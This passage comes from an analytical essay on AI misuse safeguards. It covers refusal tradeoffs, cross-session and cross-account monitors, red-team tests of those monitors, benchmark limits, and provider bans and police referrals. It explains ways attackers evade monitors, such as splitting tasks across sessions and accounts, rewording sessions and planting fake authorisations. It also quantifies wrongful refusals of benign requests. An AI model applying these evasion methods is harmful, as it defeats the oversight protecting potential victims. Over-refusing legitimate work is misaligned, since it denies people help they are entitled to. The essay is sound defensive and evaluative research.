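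| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but wrongly refused twice as many benign requests, about 30% of them. Astra did better than GPT-5.4 on all three measures. So training can reduce both kinds of error at once when harmful and harmless requests differ in a way that a model can learn to recognise.

Even then, extra caution means refusing more benign requests. SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards on, and OpenAI reports that it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99% for Sol. Suppose that 1% of the biology requests a provider receives should be refused. Among 10,000 requests, Astra would then stop about 17 more harmful ones than Sol and refuse about 366 more benign ones. That is about 22 extra wrong refusals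 for each extra harmful request stopped, which is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request does more than 22 times as much harm as answering a benign one does good.

These tests also understate the burden on professionals, because they label requests, not the people who send them. Astra's safety score rises when it withholds dangerous details about a virus, even if the person asking is a vaccine researcher who is entitled to them. A model could score perfectly in all three columns and still be of little use to that researcher.

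### What a stated purpose is worth

The statement "I am authorised to test this" becomes less informative about a user's authorisation once the provider rewards users for including it. Suppose that 30% of honest testers and 10% of thieves include it in their login requests. The likelihood ratio is then one-third, so the statement lowers the probability of harm from 1% to 0.3%. If the provider starts answering only requests that contain it, thieves have a strong reason to add it, while some honest testers won't know that they should. Once every thief and 60% of honest testers include it, the statement raises the probability of harm from 1% to 1.7%.

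A more detailed claim gives the model something to check. If a user names a client and says the client approved the test, but later asks who owns the server, the contradiction is evidence of a lie. A consistent story is much weaker evidence of honesty, especially now that a language model can write a convincing contract in seconds.

The advice OpenAI received from its outside cybersecurity advisers has the same limit. OpenAI says they recommended keeping many kinds of authorised vulnerability research available when the research concerns open-source software, lab environments or systems the user owns, and when the output is limited to defensive work such as testing a patch. A safeguard can often recognise open-source code and can check whether the answer contains a patch, but it usually has to rely on the user's word about who owns a private server.

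### Judging by severity alone

A provider could instead ignore the person and look only at how much damage an answer could do. Irregular suggests several criteria for this. Techniques taught in an undergraduate degree are easy to find elsewhere, so withholding them prevents little harm. Expert techniques are harder to find and useful to fewer people. An attack script for a newly published flaw is more dangerous than one for an old flaw that most systems have patched.

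OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 also set many of its limits by type of activity. It allowed security education, debugging and human-led searches for flaws in code. It prohibited malicious uses and some high-risk research, such as long autonomous searches for vulnerabilities and chained attacks on other people's live systems.

The threshold rule, which allows an answer when the odds of harm are below the benefit divided by the harm, shows when severity alone is enough to decide a request. In the login example, the lowest odds were 1 to 4,950, for a user with the owner's written approval, and the highest were 20 to 99, for a user with a suspicious history. The provider should therefore answer even the user with the suspicious history if the harm is less than about 5 times the benefit, and refuse even the user with written approval if the harm is more than 4,950 times the benefit. Between those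 limits, which are about a thousandfold apart, the right decision can depend on who is asking.

Safeguards can therefore judge by severity alone when a request is mild, such as the question about household chemicals, or among the most serious. For example, OpenAI's programmes for vetted biologists and security researchers still don't permit the highest-risk categories of help, even for users with a verified identity.

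The login request is probably in the middle. A provider that allowed a check of one password but refused a check of ten thousand could block legitimate work and still allow serious harm. Companies that look after many customers have honest reasons to check leaked credentials in bulk, while someone with a single working password for a hospital's network could do enormous damage. The potential harm depends on whose server it is and what the user does next, and the request may not show either.

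Where providers draw the line between requests to allow and refuse also changes as models improve. In July 2026 OpenAI considered broad access to dual-use cyber capabilities a net benefit, because its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-defended systems. By September it had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without human guidance. It expected the new safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants. If providers respond to each advance by refusing more, defenders will lose help they could previously get without proving who they were.

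Harm that builds up from mild requests is a different problem, because there may be no single request that even a stricter filter would refuse. Irregular gives the example of a port scanner, a program that looks for open entry points on a computer. It consists of a script that counts through a list and some code that connects to a given port, and a user can ask for the two separately. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts into a harmful workflow. A safeguard that judges each request by itself could judge every step correctly and still allow the user to complete the attack.

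## What does comparing a user's sessions over time add?

A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier sessions and uses it in later decisions, so a provider can notice when harmless-looking pieces, such as the two halves of a port scanner, fit together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) introduced "stateful defenses", which check a user's stream of queries for misuse. Several research groups built and tested monitors of this kind in 2026.

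Harmful tasks tend to succeed more often when they are divided among sessions. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine language models on two harmful tasks. The average success rate was 18.7% when the whole task came in one message, 26% when it was spread over several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% when it was spread over separate sessions, although a few models were no more vulnerable to divided tasks. Dividing a task can also hide it from monitors. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor reading one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack that was split into steps within a conversation, but only about 20% of attacks spread over several accounts.

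### Counting what a user has gathered

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a list of the capabilities each user has obtained. A capability is something usable that a session produced, such as a working piece of code. Experts list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the AI system's outputs, but not the user's messages, and marks which of the listed capabilities they supplied. Magnet then combines the marks from all of a user's sessions, counting a capability as gathered if at least one session supplied it. It flags the user once the combined list covers a set fraction of the capabilities for any one attack.

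Suppose an attack requires capabilities A, B, C and D, and the provider flags anyone who has gathered three of them.

| Session | Supplied in this session | Gathered so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | No flag |
| 2 | Nothing on the list | A | No flag |
| 3 | A and C | A, C | No flag |
| 4 | D | A, C, D | Flag |

No single session supplied more than two of the four capabilities. The harmless second session did not weaken the evidence, although it would have lowered an average, and getting A again in the third session made no difference. A provider that required all four capabilities would not flag the user until they had everything. Requiring only two would have led it to flag the user after the third session, but also to flag many more honest people.

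Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The per-session detector judges each session separately. The compression detector selects the 20 messages in a user's history that most resemble descriptions of known attacks, and a language model gives one verdict on them together. F1 combines precision and recall (twice their product, divided by their sum). The test set was balanced, and the published percentages fit 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. The counts in the last two columns are based on that split.

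| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Most of the improvement comes from using a user's history in any form. Magnet caught 51 more attacks than the per-session detector but only five more than the compression detector, which also looks across sessions. A difference of five is too small to show which way of using history is better.

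The high precision also depends on half of the scenarios being harmful. Magnet's six false alarms amount to a false positive rate of 3.6%, so if only 1% of users were harmful, its precision would fall to about 18%.

Magnet should do better than the compression detector when somebody floods the record with repeated material, because repeats add nothing to Magnet's list. Isak and Dressman tested this by copying one session of each attack many times. With 25 copies, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the compression detector and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. The compression detector keeps 20 messages, and its recall dropped sharply at 20 copies, when copies of a single message could fill all 20 places. But at 15 copies it did better than Magnet, with 71% against 62%. Since copies can't remove anything from Magnet's list, the changes in Magnet's recall probably come from the language model marking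 the same session differently on different runs. The test used 100 attacks, so differences of several points could be chance.

### Capability and intent

Magnet ignores the user's messages because Isak and Dressman think monitors should track capability separately from intent. Users can easily lie about their purpose, but it is harder for them to disguise what the system produced. Isak and Dressman still want providers to keep evidence of intent, but as a separate signal, so that each organisation can decide how much weight to give it.

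This makes sense for harm that someone assembles from parts, but it helps less when legitimate and harmful users need the same parts. A firm that tests its clients' staff with fake phishing emails needs much of what a real phisher needs, and both would end up with the same list. Isak and Dressman drew their harmless scenarios from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts, so they didn't test Magnet on honest professionals who had gathered a complete set of parts. Its precision could be far lower among those users, who are the ones a provider would find hardest to judge.

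Magnet also never removes a capability once it has marked a user as having it. This is partly right, because a user who obtained a program in March still has it in June, even if their role has changed. But wrong marks stay too. Suppose the language model wrongly marks each of the four capabilities in 0.5% of harmless sessions, independently. After 20 sessions, an honest user has a 0.3% chance of appearing to have gathered at least three. After 200 sessions, the chance is 53%. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attack histories and found that all three detectors still performed fairly well, but that test doesn't measure how often the detectors flag long, entirely honest histories. A provider could let marks expire, but a patient attacker could then wait until they did.

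Magnet can identify users who are equipped to do harm, but it can't detect when one of them starts doing it. A tester might gather A, B, C and D for clients over a year. Magnet flags the account, a reviewer sees that the work is legitimate, and the provider clears it. If the tester then uses the same tools against a victim, the list doesn't change, because all four are already on it.

### Linking similar sessions across accounts

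Both Magnet and an ordinary account history assume that the provider knows which sessions belong to the same person. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built avoids this assumption by grouping sessions that resemble each other, whichever account they come from. It works while the traffic is coming in:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score, using only the current conversation.
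2. The system converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together.
3. It adds the conversation to the closest existing cluster, or starts a new one if nothing is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations and discards exact copies.
4. If the new request is quite suspicious by itself, or if enough moderately suspicious conversations have built up in its cluster, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

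The system compares each request with the cluster centres, which is much quicker than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The language model in the last step reads only a few cases, so the delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues hid attacks on cybersecurity exercises in a large stream of harmless coding and web-browsing conversations. They counted an attack campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of campaigns, depending on its settings, at false positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%, while a standard monitor caught 75.0% at a false positive rate of 2.72%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% and the standard monitor 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%.

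At a rate of 1.47%, the stateful monitor would wrongly refuse 14,700 out of a million harmless conversations. The standard monitor would wrongly refuse just as many, so the stateful monitor's extra 11 percentage points of recall come with no additional wrongful refusals. But if only 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of refusals would be correct, even if the monitor caught every harmful conversation. Brown and colleagues also report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as the amount of harmless traffic grows very large.

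A provider can catch more campaigns by accepting more false alarms. At 100 to 1, the stateful monitor could catch 85.0% of campaigns while refusing 4.30% of harmless conversations, whereas the standard monitor refused 9.01% to catch as many. The stateful monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier, often before the most harmful stages.

Clustering can work well for users whose roles shift because it judges requests and doesn't need a verdict on the whole person. As with per-request judgment, a clean record doesn't offset a suspicious request. Clustering could also help with stolen accounts. In the case of the hacktivist with the exposed API keys, it might have brought the malicious sessions back together and left the owners' sessions alone.

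Clustering sessions can also make a stranger's conduct count against an honest user. If criminals are attacking a particular kind of server, a tester hired to check the same kind of server may end up in their cluster. If a freelancer works for a client in the morning and attacks a victim in the evening, both sessions may fall in one cluster, and the monitor can't tell which one the system's owner approved. The tests don't measure these problems either, because they counted every attempt at the hacking exercises as forbidden and used only ordinary software and web tasks as harmless traffic.

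### Users who adapt, and people with several accounts

Most of these evaluations assume that attackers don't respond to the monitor. Isak and Dressman state this assumption for Magnet, and they also assume that each attacker stays on one account. In Brown and colleagues' evaluation, by contrast, six testers who could see the monitor's scores and clusters spent two months trying to defeat it, using 1,159 user IDs in 2,985 sessions.

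The testers found two weaknesses. Superficial changes could spread related sessions across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to compare each request with several related clusters and to show the language model only the strongest evidence. The revised monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead it with fake approvals and similar material. It also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, which it was not designed to detect, because the testers reused variants of the same technique even after switching accounts.

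This is encouraging, because an attacker who keeps trying leaves evidence. But Brown and colleagues still expect an attacker who works very hard at disguise to complete part of a task. A test with six people also can't show how well a monitor would work against thousands who have months to experiment. And someone who alternates between honest and harmful work may never need to experiment, because a harmful session that looks like their ordinary work needs no disguise.

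Isak and Dressman suggest following a person across accounts by linking accounts that share something harder to multiply than a user ID, such as a payment card, device or internet address. This could catch one person who gathers capabilities A and B on one account and C and D on another. It could also combine the records of four colleagues who share an office connection and a company card. If each colleague obtained one capability for an unrelated and honest reason, the merged record would contain all four, and Magnet would wrongly flag the colleagues as one person.

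### Why a longer record can be harder to read

One approach is to give a capable language model the user's entire history and ask whether anything is wrong. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* with a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. Of its 54 scenarios, 26 contain an attack spread over several sessions, 14 contain ordinary work, and 14 contain honest work that is structured like an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

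Azarafrooz ran the benchmark in two versions. In the original, at least one session in every attack looked suspicious by itself. For the harder version, a language model reworded the suspicious sessions to look more innocent individually, while keeping the concrete details that connected them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the scenarios in three ways: one session at a time, with the full log, and with a memory limited to the 50 entries that a program ranked as most important.

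| What the model read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-shaped honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A limited memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full log contained all the evidence, but the model that read it caught no more of the reworded attacks than the model that read sessions separately. Every log fitted easily within the amount of text the model can read, so the harmless material probably hid the few sessions that mattered. Selecting what to remember helped the model catch more reworded attacks and raise fewer false alarms about honest work.

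These numbers are small, and three false alarms in 14 scenarios would be consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 50%. Azarafrooz used one family of models and unrefined prompts, and presents the results as a first look at the three designs. The rewording was aimed only at the judge that reads single sessions, so the study did not test the limited memory against an attacker trying to defeat it.

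Every scenario in CSTM-Bench also comes with rules about what the AI agent may do, and an attack is anything that breaks them. A company that runs its own customer-service agent can write such rules. What counts as an attack is the hardest question for providers of general-purpose assistants, who often can't write such rules because the same login check is allowed for one user and forbidden for another.

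Some of the attack scenarios end with a message claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised exercise. If the monitor then withdraws its alert, the benchmark counts a missed attack, because the monitor cannot authenticate the message. This rule is sensible, but an honest tester might send the same explanation after a false alarm. The provider would need to let the tester prove the authorisation another way, for example through the client.

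A user's history can also make safeguards too lenient. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) examines how stored memories about a user can make a personalised assistant less cautious.

### Flags that come too early

Catching an attack is more useful if the provider also knows when the harm began. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how well monitors identify this timing, using about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. For each harmful transcript, they defined a harm window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it takes the action that achieves the overall goal. A monitor got credit for timing only if its first flag fell inside the window.

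The monitors were allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. Within that limit, most of them flagged between 78% and 96% of the transcripts in which a user had divided a harmful task into steps. But even the best monitor's first flag fell inside the window in only about half of those transcripts. Nearly all of the badly timed flags came too early. The true timing may be somewhat worse, because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds on the same data they used for scoring. When they chose the thresholds in advance for one of the main models, its timing scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

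An early flag can still be useful, and being a few messages early is an advantage if the flag leads to a closer look. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that they often concerned preparatory steps and that only one came before any harmful content. Allowing four extra messages before the window raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points, which means many flags were only slightly early.

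The timing of a flag matters more if the flag leads to a penalty and the user's role has changed. Suppose an account is honest in March and harmful in June. A benchmark that scores whole histories would reward a monitor for flagging a March session, because the account later does harm. But the March session was honest, and a provider that acted on the flag would punish someone for honest work. To test how monitors handle role shifts, a benchmark has to score when they flag an account as well as which account they flag. These transcripts are single conversations, so nobody yet knows how well monitors would time their flags over months of separate sessions.

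Refusals complicate the record further. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts and changed the copies so that the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful action. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A harmful request is evidence about the user even if the system refuses it, but if the record omits the refusal, the user will look like someone who got help. Magnet, by contrast, examines only outputs, so it would miss refused requests even if a user made dozens of them.

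The benchmark also offers some support for judging a system by what it does rather than by what people say to it. Some of its cases involve prompt injection, in which somebody plants an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email. A monitor that rated the malicious intent of the whole conversation did little better than chance at telling agents that obeyed the instruction from agents that ignored it, since the malicious text was present in both. When the same monitor rated only the agent's latest action, it separated them almost perfectly. For divided tasks, the two versions flagged about the same share of harmful transcripts. Rating actions is clearly better when the agent acts differently in harmful and harmless cases, but it would not distinguish a tester from a thief if the agent does the same thing for both.

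### What synthetic traffic can hide

Researchers rarely have access to real misuse, so they usually generate at least some of their test data with language models. This can make a detector look better than it is. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) based its harmful data on 24 reported cyber campaigns and used a language model to write harmless sessions for comparison. In the first attempt, each harmless session was independent of the others, while the harmful ones formed chains of 4 to 16. The harmful and harmless data were "almost trivially separable", because a detector only had to check whether sessions were connected. Real users also produce connected sessions, for example when they work on one project for a week.

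The researchers then gave the harmless data chains, file sizes and errors similar to those in the harmful data. Their detectors link an agent's actions that share, for example, a session, file or web address, and then use the links to classify each action. Across all the data, seven detectors reached F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96. Mehta and colleagues warn that the harmless data may still differ from the harmful data in ways they didn't measure, in which case the detectors would score lower on real traffic.

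The results for individual campaigns varied much more. The best detector's F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.81, even though it classified about 95% of actions correctly in every campaign. The campaign with the lowest score had very few harmful actions, and false alarms from the much larger harmless set far outnumbered them. This is the base-rate problem again, which is why Pramod and colleagues chose not to report F1.

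Their own benchmark is also largely synthetic. One language model generated all the agents' replies and simulated the results of their actions. Language models also labeled where the first harmful step occurred, and in a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. If the labels are that uncertain, some flags counted as early may be on time.

### The missing test of an honest user who turns

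All these benchmarks test whether a monitor can find harm that an attacker has spread over several steps, sessions or accounts. The attacker has a harmful aim from the start, and any harmless sessions are there as background or cover. None includes a user who does months of honest professional work, then misuses the same skills, and perhaps goes back to honest work. No published test for AI assistants seems to cover this kind of user.

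The closest equivalent is research on insider threats, employees who abuse their access to a company's systems. Much of it uses the CERT datasets, which contain synthetic logs of logins, emails, file access and web browsing at an imaginary company. *Insight-LLM* (2025) describes one version with 1,000 employees and about 32.8 million recorded activities. Experts inserted 7,316 abnormal activities for 70 of the employees, or about one in every 4,500 activities.

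*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) uses a larger version with 2,000 normal users and 99 malicious ones. Each malicious user has an attack period with a known start and end, and behaves normally before and after it. This is much closer to a role shift, because the same person acts both honestly and harmfully. The detector learns what is usual for the malicious users from their normal periods, so that it can pick out departures.

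This approach could suit AI accounts, since comparing a tester with their own past avoids treating all security work as suspicious. But the training data includes normal activity from after the attack, which a provider watching a live account would not have. The provider also wouldn't know which earlier activity was legitimate. The method also needs the harmful activity to look unusual for that person. An employee who suddenly copies thousands of files stands out, but a penetration tester who attacks a victim with the methods they used for clients the day before may not.

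A fair test for AI assistants would give the monitor pairs of long histories from people in the same profession. In each pair, one person would start misusing the system at a known date and later return to honest work, while the other would make an equally large but innocent change, such as taking a job with a new client. The test would measure how many sessions passed before the monitor flagged the misuse and how often it flagged the honest person. It would also check whether the monitor stopped treating the first person's sessions as harmful once the misuse ended. The recall figures for Magnet and the clustering monitor are evidence about divided attacks, so a provider can't use them to estimate how likely it is to detect an honest customer who starts misusing the system.

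## What do AI companies do with an account's history?

AI companies already do some of what these monitors do. They collect evidence about an account over time and act when they have enough. They publish little about how often their decisions are correct, but they describe the steps they take and give examples in their misuse reports.

OpenAI calls its process actor-level enforcement. For GPT-5.5, an account that reaches certain cyber-risk thresholds may go to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The review assesses the potential for misuse in the account's overall usage and the user's apparent intent. OpenAI prohibits malicious hacking on all its products. It may also act against dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes".

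Escalation is good evidence of some role shifts. An employee who moves from checking his company's leaked logins to checking thousands of strangers' logins would be escalating. A freelancer who tests a client's server in the morning and attacks a victim's in the evening might not be, because the work is equally aggressive both times. An honest tester who wins a more demanding contract might appear to be escalating.

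OpenAI's thresholds differ between products and change over time, and the company doesn't publish them. Secrecy makes the thresholds harder to evade but prevents outsiders from estimating how many honest users cross them.

### From closer monitoring to a ban

A flagged account doesn't have to lose access. The table lists the possible responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Who describes using it | Cost to an honest user |
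|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | OpenAI; Anthropic, to catch banned users who return | Less privacy |
| Stricter filters | OpenAI | More refusals |
| A request for proof | OpenAI invites users to apply for trusted access; Anthropic can demand identity verification | Delay and paperwork |
| Loss of the most advanced cyber capabilities | OpenAI | Some work becomes impossible |
| Suspension | OpenAI | No service for a time |
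| Ban | OpenAI and Anthropic | No service |
| Report to the authorities | OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible police attention |

OpenAI's list of responses for GPT-5.5 does not include a simple warning. The closest response is the invitation to apply for trusted access, which suggests a legitimate way to continue. At Anthropic, signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country can trigger the identity check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it.

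Under the threshold rule, milder responses need less evidence because they burden honest users less. Suppose that stricter filters are worthwhile once the odds of misuse reach 1 to 99, and that a ban would prevent the same harm but burden an honest user 20 times as much. The ban then needs odds of 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field and that its monitors may flag valuable defensive work.

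For Astra, OpenAI combined its stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts with closer monitoring. The systems monitoring high-risk users get more context, as part of an effort to handle evidence from several conversations. Accounts that already look suspicious get the closest scrutiny, so this approach does less to catch misuse by users with clean records. A high risk rating could also help to sustain itself if OpenAI counted the additional refusals as further evidence against the account.

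A refused request can also start an investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. Such work could help vaccine developers or make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic still investigated because of the combination of the research and the military institute.

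### Scoring accounts by risk

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. The score draws on safety classifiers and threat intelligence, and covers the account's activity in the chat app, the coding tool and the API.

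Guru and colleagues add the components instead of multiplying them, because a zero on one component would make a multiplied score zero, however serious the rest was. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user accidentally produces a working exploit while experimenting. The user has no harmful intent, but the exploit could still do damage, so an additive score brings the case to Anthropic's attention.

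That makes sense for deciding which cases to investigate but would be a poor way to decide whom to punish, because a high score can mean that a user is malicious, that the model's output is dangerous, or both. An honest penetration tester could score high on two of the three components.

The analysis also found that the most dangerous accounts often looked ordinary. The number of attack techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score (a correlation of 0.27). According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored spying campaign got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. It stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out successive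 stages of an attack with little human help.

What users did after breaking in was a better warning sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network) averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. But penetration testers also do this for clients. All 832 accounts had already been banned, so the comparison shows which malicious users were most dangerous, but not how to tell them from honest ones.

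### Accounts with honest work on them

Some of the misuse in Anthropic's September report came from people who also did ordinary work. One example was a small team, probably of Russian freelancers, that did both civilian and military jobs. The team created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, and in mid-May it began using Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the team contained only ordinary freelance work.

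Anthropic found the project during an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. The sessions made its purpose fairly clear. The team trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage, with targets sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", and repeatedly used a location in Donetsk Oblast as the demonstration target.

Eight of the nine accounts would have looked harmless if judged separately. Anthropic's policy in its weapons cases was to ban every account it could link to those responsible. This stops a team from moving the project to a clean account, but it may also punish a colleague who did only civilian work. In this case, even the ordinary accounts broke the rules, because the group had evaded Anthropic's ban on use from Russia. The decision would be harder for a team in a supported country, whose ordinary accounts might have broken no rules.

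A Kenyan marketer used Claude for both commercial and political work, with almost the same method. For the political work, the marketer asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets that praised a government minister or attacked the opposition while appearing to come from ordinary citizens. Posts for retail brands followed the same template, with a link in every fifth one. The commercial work was also partly deceptive, since it disguised at least one promotion as spontaneous posts. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own platform exposed the account.

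In a third case, somebody used one account to resell Claude to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model in a few days. One of them drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The warning signs were a randomly generated email address and logins through proxies (computers that relay traffic) that a banned account farm also used. Judging one user's intentions from the account's history would have mixed up all these customers.

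These reports can't show what share of users shift roles, because they cover only people whom the company caught. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a service, and half of them also do honest work on it. If the company catches 50% of those who do only harmful work but only 5% of those who mix the two, it will catch 250 of the first group and 25 of the second. People who also do honest work will then make up 9% of the misusers in its report, when their true share is half.

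Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or new, and Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because there was enough detail to classify the techniques. The share of these accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues noted that better detection may explain part of the rise.

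One Anthropic search came closer to counting individuals whose aims changed, but it counted research projects, and only within one group that the company already had reason to examine. The search covered 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### When banned users return

When Anthropic investigated the chikungunya application, it found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero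 data retention.

Larger organisations can replace accounts even faster. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning for its own models, and that it quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts instead of banning them one at a time.

To recognise a user who returns on a new account, a company needs to find something that stays the same across accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, using a program that always requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic expected more new accounts and built detectors for the operation's habits. This should work well against such a distinctive routine, but it would work less well against a thief who checks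 a few logins at a time, because many honest security workers do the same.

A ban also can't take back what a user has already obtained. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Banning the account stopped the consultant's engineering work with Claude but did not shut down the finished platform, which ran on other AI models installed locally.

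Bans still make misuse slower and more expensive, and they may stop people who aren't determined enough to return. But they are least effective against the well-organised users who can do the most harm. If the provider can't link a banned user's next account to the old one, the user also starts again with no history.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user's ChatGPT account without informing the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life.

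O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister how the company handled a ChatGPT account linked to a mass shooter in British Columbia. He wrote that an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a police referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral.

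Sources disagree about who favoured a referral and how strongly. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by a law firm critical of the company, says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' stronger but unproven allegations that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them.

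The user also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for finding people who return after a ban for violent activity, but the company discovered this account only after the suspect's name became public. It then gave the information to the police. O'Leary's letter doesn't give the date the second account was opened, so it may not have been a response to the ban. Either way, OpenAI had failed to connect an apparently new user with someone its staff had considered reporting.

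In the letter, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of repeat offenders, review the thresholds of its automated systems and set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It had already loosened its criteria for referring users to the police, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account under the new rules.

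British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province argues that a single call to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That depends on what the police would have done with the information. Outsiders would also struggle to judge OpenAI's original decision without the shooter's conversations, which the company declined to give the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

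### When to tell the police

The case shows why companies need to decide on bans and referrals separately. A company can ban a user simply for breaking its rules, but to decide on a referral it must judge what the person may do outside the service, where it can neither see nor intervene. When a company bans someone without a referral, it stops collecting evidence on that account and nobody else starts. Keeping the account open under closer monitoring might reveal more, but the company would be knowingly serving someone it considered dangerous.

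According to Edelson, OpenAI requires "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before making a referral. Applying this standard strictly avoids many false alarms but misses people who reveal only part of a plan. OpenAI was also concerned that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

Referring banned users to the police could prevent very few attacks for the number of people referred. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people banned for violent content would go on to attack someone, and that contact from the police would stop half of them. Referring 2,000 people would prevent one attack and lead the police to contact 1,998 people who would never have carried one out. Many people would accept that if the contact were a careful phone call to a parent, but not if it were an armed raid. The right threshold for referral therefore depends partly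 on how the police respond, which an AI company doesn't control.

Longer account histories could help, since repeated and increasingly specific plans are stronger evidence than one violent story. But companies still need to act on a single credible threat.

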